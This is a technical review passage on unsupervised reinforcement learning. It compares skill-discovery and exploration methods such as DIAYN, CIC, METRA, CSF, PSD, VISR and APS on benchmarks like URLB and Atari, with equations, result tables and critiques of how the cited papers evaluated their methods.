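| | No practice | Two million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | 17.7% (DrQ-v2) | 39.0% (Disagreement) |
| With a world model | 28.2% (DreamerV2) | 76.6% (Plan2Explore) |

Plan2Explore is Disagreement adapted to a world model, so the four results make a fairly good comparison. Practice adds 21 points without a model and 48 with one, while the model alone adds 11. Most of the gain comes from combining the two, as one would expect if practice mainly supplies experience from which the model learns the physics. None of the four agents learned skills.

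Three further changes took the score to 93.6%. Discarding the parts of the agent that transferred badly, described earlier in the discussion of critics, brought it to 83.1%. Adding a planner called Dyna-MPC raised it to 88.9%. Dyna-MPC plans much as DADS does, but with single actions instead of skills. The actor generates some of the candidate sequences, and the critic estimates the reward that would follow each one. The rest of the gain came from a different exploration method, LBS, which rewards the agent when an observation changes the model's estimate of the current state.

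For this score, Rajeswar and colleagues divided by the returns of DreamerV2, their underlying learner, after two million steps on each task, instead of those of URLB's reference agent. The choice makes little difference here, since dividing the same returns by URLB's reference values gives about 95%. Using DreamerV2 is also fairer in one respect, because it compares two agents with similar learning algorithms.

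A world model also changed the effect of longer practice. With DreamerV2, all three families improved overall as practice grew from 100,000 to two million steps. The full method kept improving until about four million steps. Between four and five million, performance dropped slightly in only two cases, Plan2Explore on the walker and APS on the arm. A policy can lose an old behaviour when it learns a new one, but the model is less likely to get worse because all new experience comes from the same physics.

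Yuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using state inputs. Their agent, EUCLID, learns a world model with several prediction heads (separate final layers), each trained on the experience of its own exploring policy. Given a task, the agent tries planning with each head and keeps the best one. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, it averaged 104.0% of the reference agent's return, which Yuan and colleagues describe as "basically solving" the state-based benchmark. They tried one exploration method from each family, and Disagreement worked best overall, ahead of APT and DIAYN, so this result also depends little on skill discovery.

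### Do skills add anything to the model?

When Rajeswar and colleagues used DIAYN and APS to collect experience for a world model, the skill-based methods did worse than the other two families on the walker and the quadruped, but better on the arm. Purely random actions also did well on the arm, so skills were not necessary for the good result there. Random movement keeps the arm near its starting position, which avoids the earlier problem of an actor that moves too far and misses the target.

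Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *Choreographer*, gave skills a more central role. In DIAYN, the skills have to collect the experience from which they learn, so timid skills produce narrow experience. Choreographer separates the two jobs:

1. A separate exploration method collects experience, and a world model learns from it. An existing set of recordings will also do.
2. Another network sorts the model's states into groups and gives each group a code.
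3. A policy for each code practises inside the model. One part of its reward is higher the closer it gets to the typical state of its group, and another part is higher the more varied the states it visits.
4. When a task arrives, a meta-controller learns inside the model which skill to run, and the skills themselves continue to train.

Mazzaglia and colleagues trained Choreographer with states as input, using two million steps that an RND agent had recorded earlier. It scored higher overall than CIC and all eight original methods, although on the arm it only matched CIC and ProtoRL. It also did much better than the ordinary RND agent. They take this as evidence that Choreographer makes better use of the same kind of experience. But the RND agent had neither a world model nor skills, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in this comparison.

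In the experiment from pixels, Choreographer and a plain DreamerV2 agent both explored with LBS and learned a world model, but only Choreographer learned skills. The two performed similarly up to 500,000 steps of practice. From one million steps on, Choreographer outperformed the plain agent and all the other methods in the comparison.

Much of the difference seems to come from the arm, where the plain agent got worse after 500,000 steps because its exploring policy had become a bad starting point. A set of varied skills helps by giving the meta-controller other places to start, but Rajeswar and colleagues dealt with the same problem more simply, by discarding the arm's actor and learning a new one. The experiment therefore shows that skills are a better starting point than one exploring policy, but not whether they are better than learning a new actor with a good model.

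Performance was consistently lower when Mazzaglia and colleagues froze the skills and trained only the meta-controller, which chooses among them. This agrees with the theory described earlier that no learned set of skills will contain the best policy for every reward.

Skills may be more useful for finding a reward in the first place. Mazzaglia and colleagues let several pre-trained agents search for the arm's targets for 100 episodes without any further learning. Only Choreographer and random actions found the targets in every run, while DIAYN and APS struggled. They then tested three sets of 50 goals in Meta-World, a collection of tasks for another simulated robot arm. Choreographer found the most goals using its skills, and random actions came second, ahead of the other exploration methods. The test measures only whether the agent reaches a goal at some point, not how fast it then learns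 to return.

### Is the benchmark solved?

By its own definition, URLB is solved from states and nearly solved from pixels, but high scores on some tasks partly make up for low running scores in the average. In the results of Rajeswar and colleagues, the walker scored 938 for flipping, well above the 778 of a DreamerV2 agent that had trained on flipping for two million steps. For running, the walker scored only 596, compared with 724 for an agent trained on that task, and the quadruped scored 642, compared with 904.

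Rajeswar and colleagues call for new benchmarks for a different reason, which is that practice and testing take place in almost the same environment. This suits an agent that learns the environment's physics. They tried a harder version in which the robot practised normally and then had to walk with delayed signals, noisy actions and legs of a different length. Robots that had practised still did better than those trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate changes, the practised quadruped also did better than one trained from scratch on the changed robot for a million steps. So the model can still help when the physics changes somewhat, but these tests covered only walking.

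Researchers have continued to use the benchmark. *Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) keeps the twelve state-based tasks, the two million steps of practice and the 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports returns for the same three robots learning from images, and adds a cheetah that must walk and run both forwards and backwards.

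Comparing methods of practice is still useful on tasks that a world model can already handle. EUCLID reached 104%, but it changed the learner as well as the practice, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of practice. CIC kept URLB's original learner, changed only how the agent acquired its skills, and reached 76%.

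## Why did mutual-information skills lag, and what improved them?

CIC scored 76% and DIAYN 44%, so the way DIAYN learns skills must have been a large part of its problem. Researchers disagree about what was wrong with it. Campos and colleagues, and later Strouse and colleagues, blamed a lack of exploration. In *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, the conference version of the CIC paper, Laskin, Liu and colleagues blamed discriminators that can tell only a few skills apart. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) blamed mutual information itself, because it does not depend on how far a skill takes the agent.

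### Giving the agent a reason to explore

A DIAYN agent receives its full reward in familiar states and little or none in new ones. To address this, Campos and colleagues proposed Explore, Discover and Learn, which separates exploration from skill learning much as Choreographer later did. A separate method explores first, a network sorts the states it found into groups, and a policy for each group then learns to reach that group's states.

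The groups span the whole explored area before any skill starts to learn. A skill can therefore earn a high reward for reaching a distant part of a maze, even though no skill has been there before. In Campos and colleagues' mazes, this overcame the poor coverage of the DIAYN-style agents. But the skills cannot cover areas that the exploration method missed.

Strouse and colleagues kept exploration inside skill learning. They train $M$ discriminators from different random starting weights and add a bonus for states where the discriminators disagree:

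$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i(\cdot \mid s)\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\big(q_i(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

If two discriminators are each certain but predict different skills, the bonus is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If they agree, it is zero, even when both are unsure. The bonus therefore distinguishes new states from familiar states that several skills share, which DIAYN's reward does not. In a new state, the discriminators have no shared data and tend to disagree, so the agent is rewarded for visiting. In a familiar shared state, they all learn the same uncertain prediction, so the agent earns no bonus for staying. Strouse and colleagues report that agents learned more skills with the bonus in a four-room grid and across 57 Atari games.

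### A hint in DIAYN's original tests

Part of the gap between DIAYN's original results and its URLB scores comes from the different simulators. Eysenbach and colleagues used OpenAI Gym, where Hopper's episode ends when the robot falls. URLB uses the DeepMind Control Suite, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the robot falls.

Laskin and colleagues compared three agents on both versions of Hopper: DIAYN, ICM and an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step. None of them saw the task reward. In Gym, the agent with the constant reward scored highest on the task, and DIAYN beat ICM. An agent that earns more by lasting longer learns to balance, which is part of the task, so the rule that ends the episode helps teach the task even without the task reward. With fixed-length episodes, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent both scored close to zero, while ICM did not.

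The comparison makes ICM look better than it was. Laskin and colleagues divided each score by the best return any agent reached, which was about 1,000 in Gym and about 3 in the DeepMind version. A perfect episode in the DeepMind version scores about 1,000, so ICM had not learned to hop either. The test is weak evidence that ICM prepares an agent well for Hopper, though it is good evidence that early termination helped DIAYN.

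### Room for more skills

Laskin and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how earlier methods estimate mutual information. They argue that a good estimator must explicitly encourage varied behaviour and distinguish a very large number of skills. In URLB, DIAYN used sixteen discrete codes, DADS used continuous codes of two to five numbers, and APS used continuous codes of ten numbers.

They use a grid of 100 squares to show the problem with having too few skills. If an agent has four skills and each moves to a different neighbouring square and stays there, the mutual information is as high as four skills allow, but the agent has explored only four squares. Having too many skills is also a problem, because an agent with 100 could assign one to every square and memorise the grid.

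CIC's codes consist of 64 numbers between 0 and 1. To handle them, it replaces the discriminator with a matching exercise. One round works as follows:

1. The agent draws a code $z$ at random and keeps it for 50 steps.
2. One network turns each transition $\tau = (s, s')$ into a vector $g_1(\tau)$, and another turns the code into a vector $g_2(z)$.
3. Both networks learn to match transitions with codes. They make the vectors of a transition and its own code point in similar directions, and push the vectors of mismatched pairs apart.
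4. The agent receives a reward for transitions whose vectors are far from those of earlier transitions.
5. DDPG updates the policy to earn more of this reward.

For a batch of $N$ transitions, the matching objective for code $z_i$ is

$$F = f(\tau_i, z_i) - \ln \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(\tau_j, z_i)}, \qquad f(\tau, z) = \frac{g_1(\tau)^{\top} g_2(z)}{\lVert g_1(\tau)\rVert\,\lVert g_2(z)\rVert\, T}.$$

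The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a temperature $T$ that controls how much differences in cosine matter. Suppose a batch has four transitions and $T = 0.5$. If the code's cosine is 0.9 with its own transition and 0.1 with the other three, the network in effect gives the right match a probability of 62%, and $F \approx 0.91$ nats. With four transitions, $F$ can be at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. CIC uses batches of 1,024, which raises this limit to 6.93 nats, compared with 2.77 nats for a discriminator with sixteen codes. Since the network compares vectors instead of choosing from a list, it doesn't need a separate output for each skill.

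The reward in step 4 is APT's nearest-neighbour entropy estimate, applied to transitions instead of single states. Unlike DIAYN's reward, it has no fixed upper bound.

### Which reward CIC uses

The CIC paper is inconsistent about the reward. Laskin and colleagues derive CIC from $H(\tau) - H(\tau \mid z)$, and their method diagram and algorithm table both give the reward as the sum of an entropy term and a matching term. But they state in the text that all the main experiments use only the entropy term.

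With only the entropy term in its reward, CIC gives a transition the same reward whichever code the agent was running. DIAYN's core idea was to reward skills for being recognisable, and CIC's reward does not do this directly. The codes influence the reward only by shaping the space in which CIC measures distance. CIC is therefore close to APT, with a code added to the policy's inputs and a different learned space.

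When the task arrives, the agent has to choose a code in its first 4,000 steps. It tries only codes in which all 64 numbers are equal, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These eleven candidates cover very little of the 64-dimensional range, and Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that the search isn't optimal. With so few steps, however, it did better than a random code or a more elaborate search. Their pseudocode has the agent act at random while testing the codes, which would make the returns useless for comparing them, so it is probably wrong on this point.

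### How large the improvement was

Laskin and colleagues report that CIC's returns were 79% higher than those of APS, the best earlier skill-discovery method, and 18% higher than those of ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any kind. CIC scored 0.77, APS 0.43 and ProtoRL 0.65 on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. With the ordinary mean, CIC's lead shrinks to 65% over APS and 17% over ProtoRL.

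The 79% also depends on when practice stops, since it applies after two million steps. In URLB's original experiments, APS averaged 74% after only 100,000 steps, nearly matching CIC's 76%. The two figures come from different sets of runs, but they suggest that much of CIC's lead over APS arises because CIC doesn't deteriorate during long practice.

Averages for the three robots show where CIC gained on the leading methods without skills:

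| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 82 | 73 | 74 | 76 |
| APT | 73 | 78 | 45 | 65 |
| ProtoRL | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |

APT is the closest comparison to CIC, because it uses nearly the same reward without skills. CIC does somewhat better than APT on the walker, slightly worse on the quadruped and far better on the arm. It is the only one of the three methods without a clear weakness.

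### Skills or coverage?

To find out which reward works best, Laskin and colleagues added different terms to the entropy reward and measured the scores after fine-tuning. They used five seeds and the eight tasks of the two walking robots:

| Reward during practice | Walker | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 82 | 76 |
| Entropy plus the discriminator's uncertainty | 76 | 70 |
| Entropy plus similarity of transition and code | 79 | 60 |
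| Entropy plus the discriminator's score | 79 | 45 |

Adding the discriminator's score, which rewards the agent for being recognisable, lowers the quadruped's performance by 31 points. The uncertainty term, which Laskin and colleagues take from Strouse and colleagues, does less damage but doesn't help. Laskin and colleagues think the extra terms did badly because each needs careful balancing against the entropy term. That may be right, but they don't show a balanced version that does better.

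A second experiment removed one part of CIC at a time and tracked, during practice, the reward the quadruped would have earned for standing. Performance collapsed without the matching exercise, and also when the agent kept that exercise but used the discriminator's score in place of the entropy reward. The experiment covered one task with three seeds.

The matching exercise apparently helps the agent learn a good space in which to spread out. It isn't the only way to learn one, since APT reaches 78% on the quadruped without any codes. The best evidence that the skills themselves matter is that the choice of code substantially changed how well the quadruped stood and ran before fine-tuning. Having several starting points may also explain CIC's advantage on the arm, where a single exploring policy often ends up in a bad place.

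Laskin and colleagues did not compare CIC with a policy that has no skill codes but earns its reward in the same learned space, which would have been the most informative test. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of CIC's gain comes from having skills. The evidence suggests that better coverage accounts for more of it.

### Why covering everything fails

Coverage may explain most of CIC's success, but Park and colleagues argue that simply exploring, without skills, fails for complicated bodies. Ant has a 29-dimensional state, and its legs can take practically endless combinations of angles and speeds, so an agent that seeks new states can keep discovering new poses without going anywhere. They make the same objection to the remedies of Campos and colleagues and of Strouse and colleagues, which also try to cover the entire environment.

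In their experiments, exploration methods such as APT, RND and Disagreement mostly produced chaotic movement and covered little ground with Ant. CIC also left large areas unexplored, despite its entropy reward. An agent with limited capacity cannot cover most states, so the objective needs to specify which differences between states matter most.

### How METRA pays for distance

METRA replaces the KL divergence in mutual information with Wasserstein distance, which grows as the states of different skills move farther apart.

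This requires a measure of distance between states. An earlier method, LSD, used the ordinary straight-line distance between state vectors. It rewarded the agent for moving far in a learned space $\phi$, subject to a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how quickly a function's output can change:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert.$$

Without such a limit, the network could represent a tiny difference in posture as a large distance. In Park and colleagues' tests, LSD learned to move around when the robot's state was a list of numbers, but failed when the robot saw only images, because straight-line distance between images has little to do with distance travelled. Waving a leg in front of the camera can change more pixels than walking several metres.

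METRA uses temporal distance instead, the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. This depends on the robot's physics and not on how the agent observes it. With some simplifications, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s')\rVert \le 1$$

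for every pair of states one step apart. The code $z$ is a direction in the learned space, and each step earns as much reward as it advances the agent in that direction. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total for an episode is $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^{\top} z$. An agent that walks out and back earns nothing.

If each step covers at most one unit in the learned space, two states whose shortest route takes $k$ steps can be at most $k$ units apart. A bent knee that takes three steps to straighten can therefore produce a difference of at most three, while a place 200 steps away can produce a difference of 200. If $\phi$ has only two outputs, it scores highest when they encode position.

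In a corridor with one skill for each direction and episodes of 200 steps, a DIAYN discriminator might identify the skill with certainty after ten steps. The agent then receives a reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per step, or about 132 over the remaining 190 steps, whether it keeps walking or stands still. Under METRA, if each step of walking covers one unit of the learned space, an agent that stops after ten steps receives a total reward of 10, while one that keeps walking receives 200.

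During training, the agent samples a direction and runs the skill for an episode. It then updates $\phi$ to increase progress along that direction, with a penalty for steps longer than one unit, and updates the policy with soft actor-critic. Park and colleagues compare the result to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions in which they vary most. They prove that the two are equivalent for a squared, linear version of METRA under simplifying assumptions. On Ant, and on a humanoid with only images as input, the two outputs of $\phi$ came to represent position on the floor.

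To simplify the problem, METRA considers only skills that move in a straight line through the learned space, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may limit variety. It also treats the distance between two states as the same in both directions, although falling off a ledge may take far fewer steps than climbing back.

### Did METRA's skills help with tasks?

Park and colleagues tested METRA on Ant and Half Cheetah with states as input, and on a quadruped, a humanoid and a simulated kitchen with images as input. No episode ended early, and the agents had no hint that position mattered, although the quadruped and humanoid had a coloured floor from which they could infer their position. Only METRA learned to move the quadruped and humanoid around from images.

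The METRA paper tested skills on five tasks by freezing them and training a meta-controller to choose a new one every 25 or 50 steps. It compared METRA with DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD, though DADS needed too much compute to run on images. In three tasks, the robot received a reward of 10 for getting within three units of a random goal. In another, Ant received 2.5 for each of four goals it had to reach in turn, and in the last, Half Cheetah received 1 for every hurdle it jumped. METRA performed best or nearly best on all five tasks, with four seeds each.

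Four of these five tasks require the robot to get somewhere, which is what METRA rewards during practice. The comparison also includes only methods that learn skills, so it shows which method's skills were most useful, but not how much faster an agent learns a task with them than from scratch.

### Is it still mutual information?

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success doesn't require giving up mutual information. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They analyse how METRA learns its space and how it rewards the policy, and reach different conclusions about the two.

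METRA's theory requires a limit on every step, but its algorithm uses a single multiplier to enforce all the limits together. Zheng and colleagues conclude that METRA therefore limits the average squared length of a step, which should settle at 1. In a long run on Ant, the average was 0.9884, and individual lengths varied.

Zheng and colleagues' analysis ignores METRA's cap on the credit for a short step because the cap is so small, at 0.001. But a smaller cap makes the constraint stricter, because short steps can do less to make up for long ones. Once the multiplier settles, squared lengths can exceed 1 by no more than 0.001 on average, so the constraint is closer to a limit on each step than they suggest. They did find that METRA's performance was robust to the size of the cap, so the difference may matter little in practice.

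Their next argument links the constraint to a contrastive objective similar to CIC's matching exercise. Write $\Delta = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for one step in the learned space. A lower bound on the mutual information between transitions and codes is

$$I(S,S';Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top} z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\Delta^{\top} z'}\big]\Big],$$

where $z'$ is a randomly drawn code. The first term is METRA's own. The second penalises long steps, and for codes of unit length in $d$ dimensions it is approximately $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/2d$. METRA's penalty also depends on the squared length, so the two objectives nearly coincide. With two dimensions, the predicted coefficient is 0.25, and Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23. When they replaced METRA's objective for $\phi$ with the contrastive one, Ant covered as much ground as before.

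The policy is a different matter, because METRA rewards it with $\Delta^{\top} z$ alone and drops the penalty. With two-dimensional codes, the two versions pay the following for a single step:

| Step in the learned space | METRA's reward | Full mutual-information bound |
|---|---|---|
| One unit along the code's direction | 1 | 0.76 |
| No movement | 0 | 0 |
| One unit sideways | 0 | −0.24 |

The full bound includes a penalty that makes an agent better off standing still if it cannot yet move in the right direction. Zheng and colleagues call this penalty an anti-exploration term. When they put it back into the policy's reward, their method failed to discover skills on Ant.

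That method, contrastive successor features (CSF), learns $\phi$ with the contrastive objective and rewards the policy as METRA does, but it changes the critic to predict successor features, which are the expected discounted sum of features under a policy. Here the features are the steps $\Delta$, so the critic outputs a vector $\psi(s,a,z)$ that estimates how far the agent will travel in each dimension. The value of an action for skill $z$ is $\psi(s,a,z)^{\top} z$. CSF has three fewer settings to tune than METRA and adds one new one.

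CSF performed about as well as METRA. Across six environments with ten seeds, it covered a similar area in four, did much better with a robot arm that moves objects in a bin, and did worse with the quadruped. With a meta-controller, it beat METRA when Ant had to reach several goals, did worse when the quadruped had to reach one, and came close on the other three tasks. Both methods beat DIAYN, CIC, DADS and VISR in most settings.

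These results come after much more practice than URLB allows. Zheng and colleagues had the robots with state inputs practise for 64 million steps, 32 times URLB's maximum, before training the meta-controller. They also found that both methods were sensitive to the number of dimensions in the code, and used different numbers for different robots. Someone with a new robot would have to find a suitable number without knowing the task.

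The dispute is partly about terminology. Zheng and colleagues make a good case that one can learn METRA's space by maximising a bound on mutual information, but their experiment shows that a policy trained on that bound alone does not learn useful skills. They interpret the reward that does work as an information bottleneck, which is one mutual information minus another. On that reading, the reward belongs to the same mathematical family as DIAYN's objective but is a different quantity.

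Their other experiments also suggest that mutual information cannot be the whole explanation. Performance collapsed when they replaced the product $\Delta^{\top} z$ in their estimator with a general network or with either of two other formulas. Mutual information does not depend on the estimator, so if it alone explained the success, any sufficiently accurate estimator should work. The product $\Delta^{\top} z$ builds in an assumption that skills are directions of travel, and this assumption seems to account for much of the success that METRA attributes to Wasserstein distance.

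### Skills that differ in rhythm

Moving as far as possible is also a narrow goal. In *Periodic Skill Discovery*, Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out that METRA strongly favours fast movement, so its objective does not reward learning the same gait at several speeds. Their method, PSD, gives each skill a number $L$ and trains it to repeat its movement every $2L$ steps.

PSD arranges the states of a movement around a circle of diameter $L$ in a learned space. States $L$ steps apart should lie on opposite sides, and $2L$ equal steps should complete the circle. Each step should therefore have length $L\sin(\pi/2L)$, which is about 1.57 for $L = 20$. The reward is highest for a step of exactly this length, so the agent gains nothing by moving faster. With $L = 20$, Ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended.

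Park, Cho and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a meta-controller on two kinds of task, jumping over irregularly placed hurdles and crossing ground with varying friction. The table gives average returns over ten seeds. CSD, a method related to METRA, gives more weight to changes that are hard for the agent to make.

| Task | DIAYN | DADS | CSD | METRA | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, hurdles | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
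| Walker, hurdles | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 1.3 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 5.4 ± 1.4 |
| Half Cheetah, friction | 13.2 ± 3.4 | 12.4 ± 2.9 | 12.5 ± 3.8 | 30.1 ± 13.1 | 43.4 ± 19.1 |
| Walker, friction | 4.6 ± 1.2 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 5.3 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 8.7 ± 1.7 |

PSD has the highest average on every task, though its results vary widely with Half Cheetah. METRA earns two to three times as much reward as DIAYN with Half Cheetah but only slightly more with the walker. These results suggest that the tasks require more than travelling far.

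However, the practice phase did include some information about the tasks. PSD does not encourage the agent to go anywhere, so Park, Cho and colleagues added a reward for forward velocity during practice. They gave every other method the same reward, which keeps the comparison fair, but it means all the agents had practised moving forward before facing tasks that require it. PSD can also run without the velocity reward by adding METRA's reward to its own. This combined agent could vary its direction and rhythm separately, but it did not produce the results in the table.

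*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) applies rewards for movement through a learned space to Atari games. As it plays, the paper's agent, Wayfarer, learns features of the screen that change slowly. For each feature $u$, it trains one skill to increase the feature and another to decrease it, with a reward of $u(s') - u(s)$ or its negative. This has the same form as METRA's reward with a code that points along a single axis. On a set of ten difficult games, Lintunen and Machado report the best results among agents trained on a single stream of experience. Wayfarer learns its skills and the game at the same time, so these results are not evidence that a separate reward-free phase would help.

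## Can an agent serve a new reward without further training?

An agent that fine-tunes a skill or trains a meta-controller needs more training after it receives the reward. In zero-shot transfer, the agent uses the reward only to calculate a code $z$, then runs the skill with that code. To do this, the agent must have learned during practice how each skill's value depends on the reward. Successor features are one way to learn this. CSF uses them to train its skills, but an agent can also use them to choose a skill for a new reward.

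### Calculating a skill's value for a new reward

Suppose a function $\varphi(s)$ describes each state with a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \varphi(s)^{\top} w$. The weights $w$ specify the task. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_{t+1})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \varphi(s_{t+1})\Big]^{\top} w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w.$$

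The vector $\psi^{\pi}$ holds the successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of the features. It does not depend on the reward, so the agent can learn it during practice by treating each feature as a reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed this method from Peter Dayan's successor representation, which gives the expected number of visits to each state.

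When the task arrives, the agent only has to find $w$. It takes a batch of states whose rewards it knows and fits the weights by linear regression:

$$w = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s)\varphi(s)^{\top}\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s)\,r(s)\big].$$

For example, suppose a robot has two features: whether it is off the ground (1 or 0) and its forward speed in metres per second. It gets a reward of 2 while airborne and not moving forward, and a reward of 1 while on the ground and moving at 2 metres per second. These two samples give $w = (2, 0.5)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a skill's successor features are 100 times its average features, so the agent can calculate the value of three skills it learned earlier:

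| Skill | Share of time airborne | Average speed | Successor features | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping on the spot | 0.4 | 0 | (40, 0) | 80 |
| Trotting | 0.1 | 1.0 | (10, 100) | 70 |
| Bounding | 0.3 | 0.8 | (30, 80) | 100 |

The agent picks bounding without having tried any of the skills on the task.

The agent can often do better than running one skill throughout by using generalised policy improvement, which the 2016 paper also introduced. At every step, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its skills. If the successor features are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good as each skill alone.

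A more ambitious version trains a single network $\psi(s,a,z)$ for a continuous range of codes. Each skill $z$ learns to maximise the reward $\varphi(s)^{\top} z$, so the agent can use the fitted weights $w$ as the code of the skill to run. This skill is optimal if the new reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and training has worked perfectly.

### When the features miss the reward

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that even sensible features can fail. Suppose an agent moves around a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and its features are its position $(x, y)$. It must reach a small target at $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the reward is 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ peaks inside the square, so this reward lies outside the span of the features (the set of all their weighted sums).

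The regression still produces weights, which are about $(0.015, 0.015)$ if the stored states cover the square evenly and 1% of them lie in the target. The agent then maximises $0.015x + 0.015y$ by going to the corner at $(1, 1)$ and staying there. At best, it passes through the target on the way. If the target is in the centre, both weights are zero, so the regression gives no direction.

The features do not have to reproduce the reward exactly, though. Touati and colleagues also consider a ring of states, like the twelve positions on a clock. The features are the sine and cosine of the agent's angle, and the reward is 1 at three o'clock and 0 elsewhere. This reward is outside the span too, but the regression fits a smooth wave that peaks at three o'clock. An agent that maximises the wave takes the shorter route to three o'clock. These two features are enough to reach any position on a ring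 of any size.

The agent therefore needs a fitted reward that leads to the same behaviour as the real one. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees are possible even for rewards outside the span of the agent's features. But an agent cannot check whether its features will suit a reward it has not yet seen.

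### Getting the features from skill discovery

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, obtained the features from a discriminator. In DIAYN, skill $z$ earns the reward $\log q(z \mid s)$, plus a constant. With successor features, the skill for task $w$ earns $\varphi(s)^{\top} w$. Their method, VISR, makes the code and the task weights the same vector and chooses a discriminator for which

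$$\log q(w \mid s) = \varphi(s)^{\top} w + \text{constant}.$$

Both vectors have length one, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between them. As the discriminator learns to recognise skills, it also learns features that can express a future reward. Hansen and colleagues assume that a reasonable task will depend on aspects of the environment that the agent can control.

They tested VISR on 57 Atari games. The agent collected its own experience for 250 million steps without the game's score, then had up to 100,000 steps with it. During the rewarded steps, it ran skills with random codes and fitted the weights to the rewards it received. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the human level:

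| Agent | Median | Mean | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISR | 8.99 | 109.16 | 12 |
| VISR with random features | 3.60 | 40.01 | 10 |
| DIAYN with 5 codes | 1.55 | 16.65 | 6 |
| DIAYN with 50 codes | −2.53 | −24.13 | 0 |
| Constant reward at every step, no game score | 0.29 | 41.19 | 8 |

The learned features clearly helped, but the mean is misleading because a few games have very high scores. On the median game, VISR covered only 9% of the distance from random play to the human level. The constant-reward agent learned only to stay alive, yet it reached the human level on eight games. VISR also received the signal that a game had ended, so some of its success may also come from learning to stay alive.

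Hansen and colleagues also used the same rewarded episodes to compare regression with keeping the random code that had earned the most reward. Regression raised the median from 3.45 to 8.99 and did better on 41 games, with one tie. Regression can use rewards received under many different codes, whereas picking the best episode ignores all the others.

Like DIAYN, VISR gives the agent little reason to explore. *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) therefore adds APT's reward for visiting varied states to VISR's reward. The paper illustrates why with two grid worlds in which the agent must fetch keys to reach a target. VISR did better than APT with one key, but APT did much better with two, because the agent had to explore further.

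APS also collected 250 million steps of its own experience. On 26 Atari games, its median score was 49.18 when the agent only inferred the code, and 58.80 when it then fine-tuned for 60,000 steps. VISR's median was 31.87 after the same fine-tuning, so APS scored higher even without fine-tuning, although these comparisons used only three to five seeds.

### Zero training can still require many rewards

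These agents did no further training on the task, but they still needed a lot of information about the reward. VISR used up to 100,000 rewarded steps, as many as URLB allows for fine-tuning, and APS used up to 40,000. Both had only five weights to fit, so most of the steps were probably needed to find informative rewards.

Touati and colleagues call a method few-shot if the agent learns about the task from a set of rewarded samples, even if it does no planning or training. They call it truly zero-shot only if the agent receives the reward as an explicit function, such as "1 at this location and 0 elsewhere". The agent can then apply the function to states it has already stored, without taking a step in the environment.

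An agent can also receive reward information during its initial training. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train an agent on a known task and store the separate components of its reward, such as progress and a penalty for movement. The agent also learns from alternative rewards, made by multiplying the components' weights by factors between 0.25 and 4. Afterwards, a user can change the balance between the components without retraining. This is zero-shot adjustment, but it has no reward-free phase, because the agent pursues the original task while collecting experience and has access to the reward components throughout.

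### One code for every reward

VISR's features come from recognising skills, and nothing ensures that they are the best features for calculating values. Forward-backward representations, or FB, learn the features and the predictions together. They start from the successor measure $M^{\pi}(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Like state occupancy, these numbers give a policy's value for any reward, but a complete table of them would be far too large. FB approximates it with two networks:

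$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s'),$$

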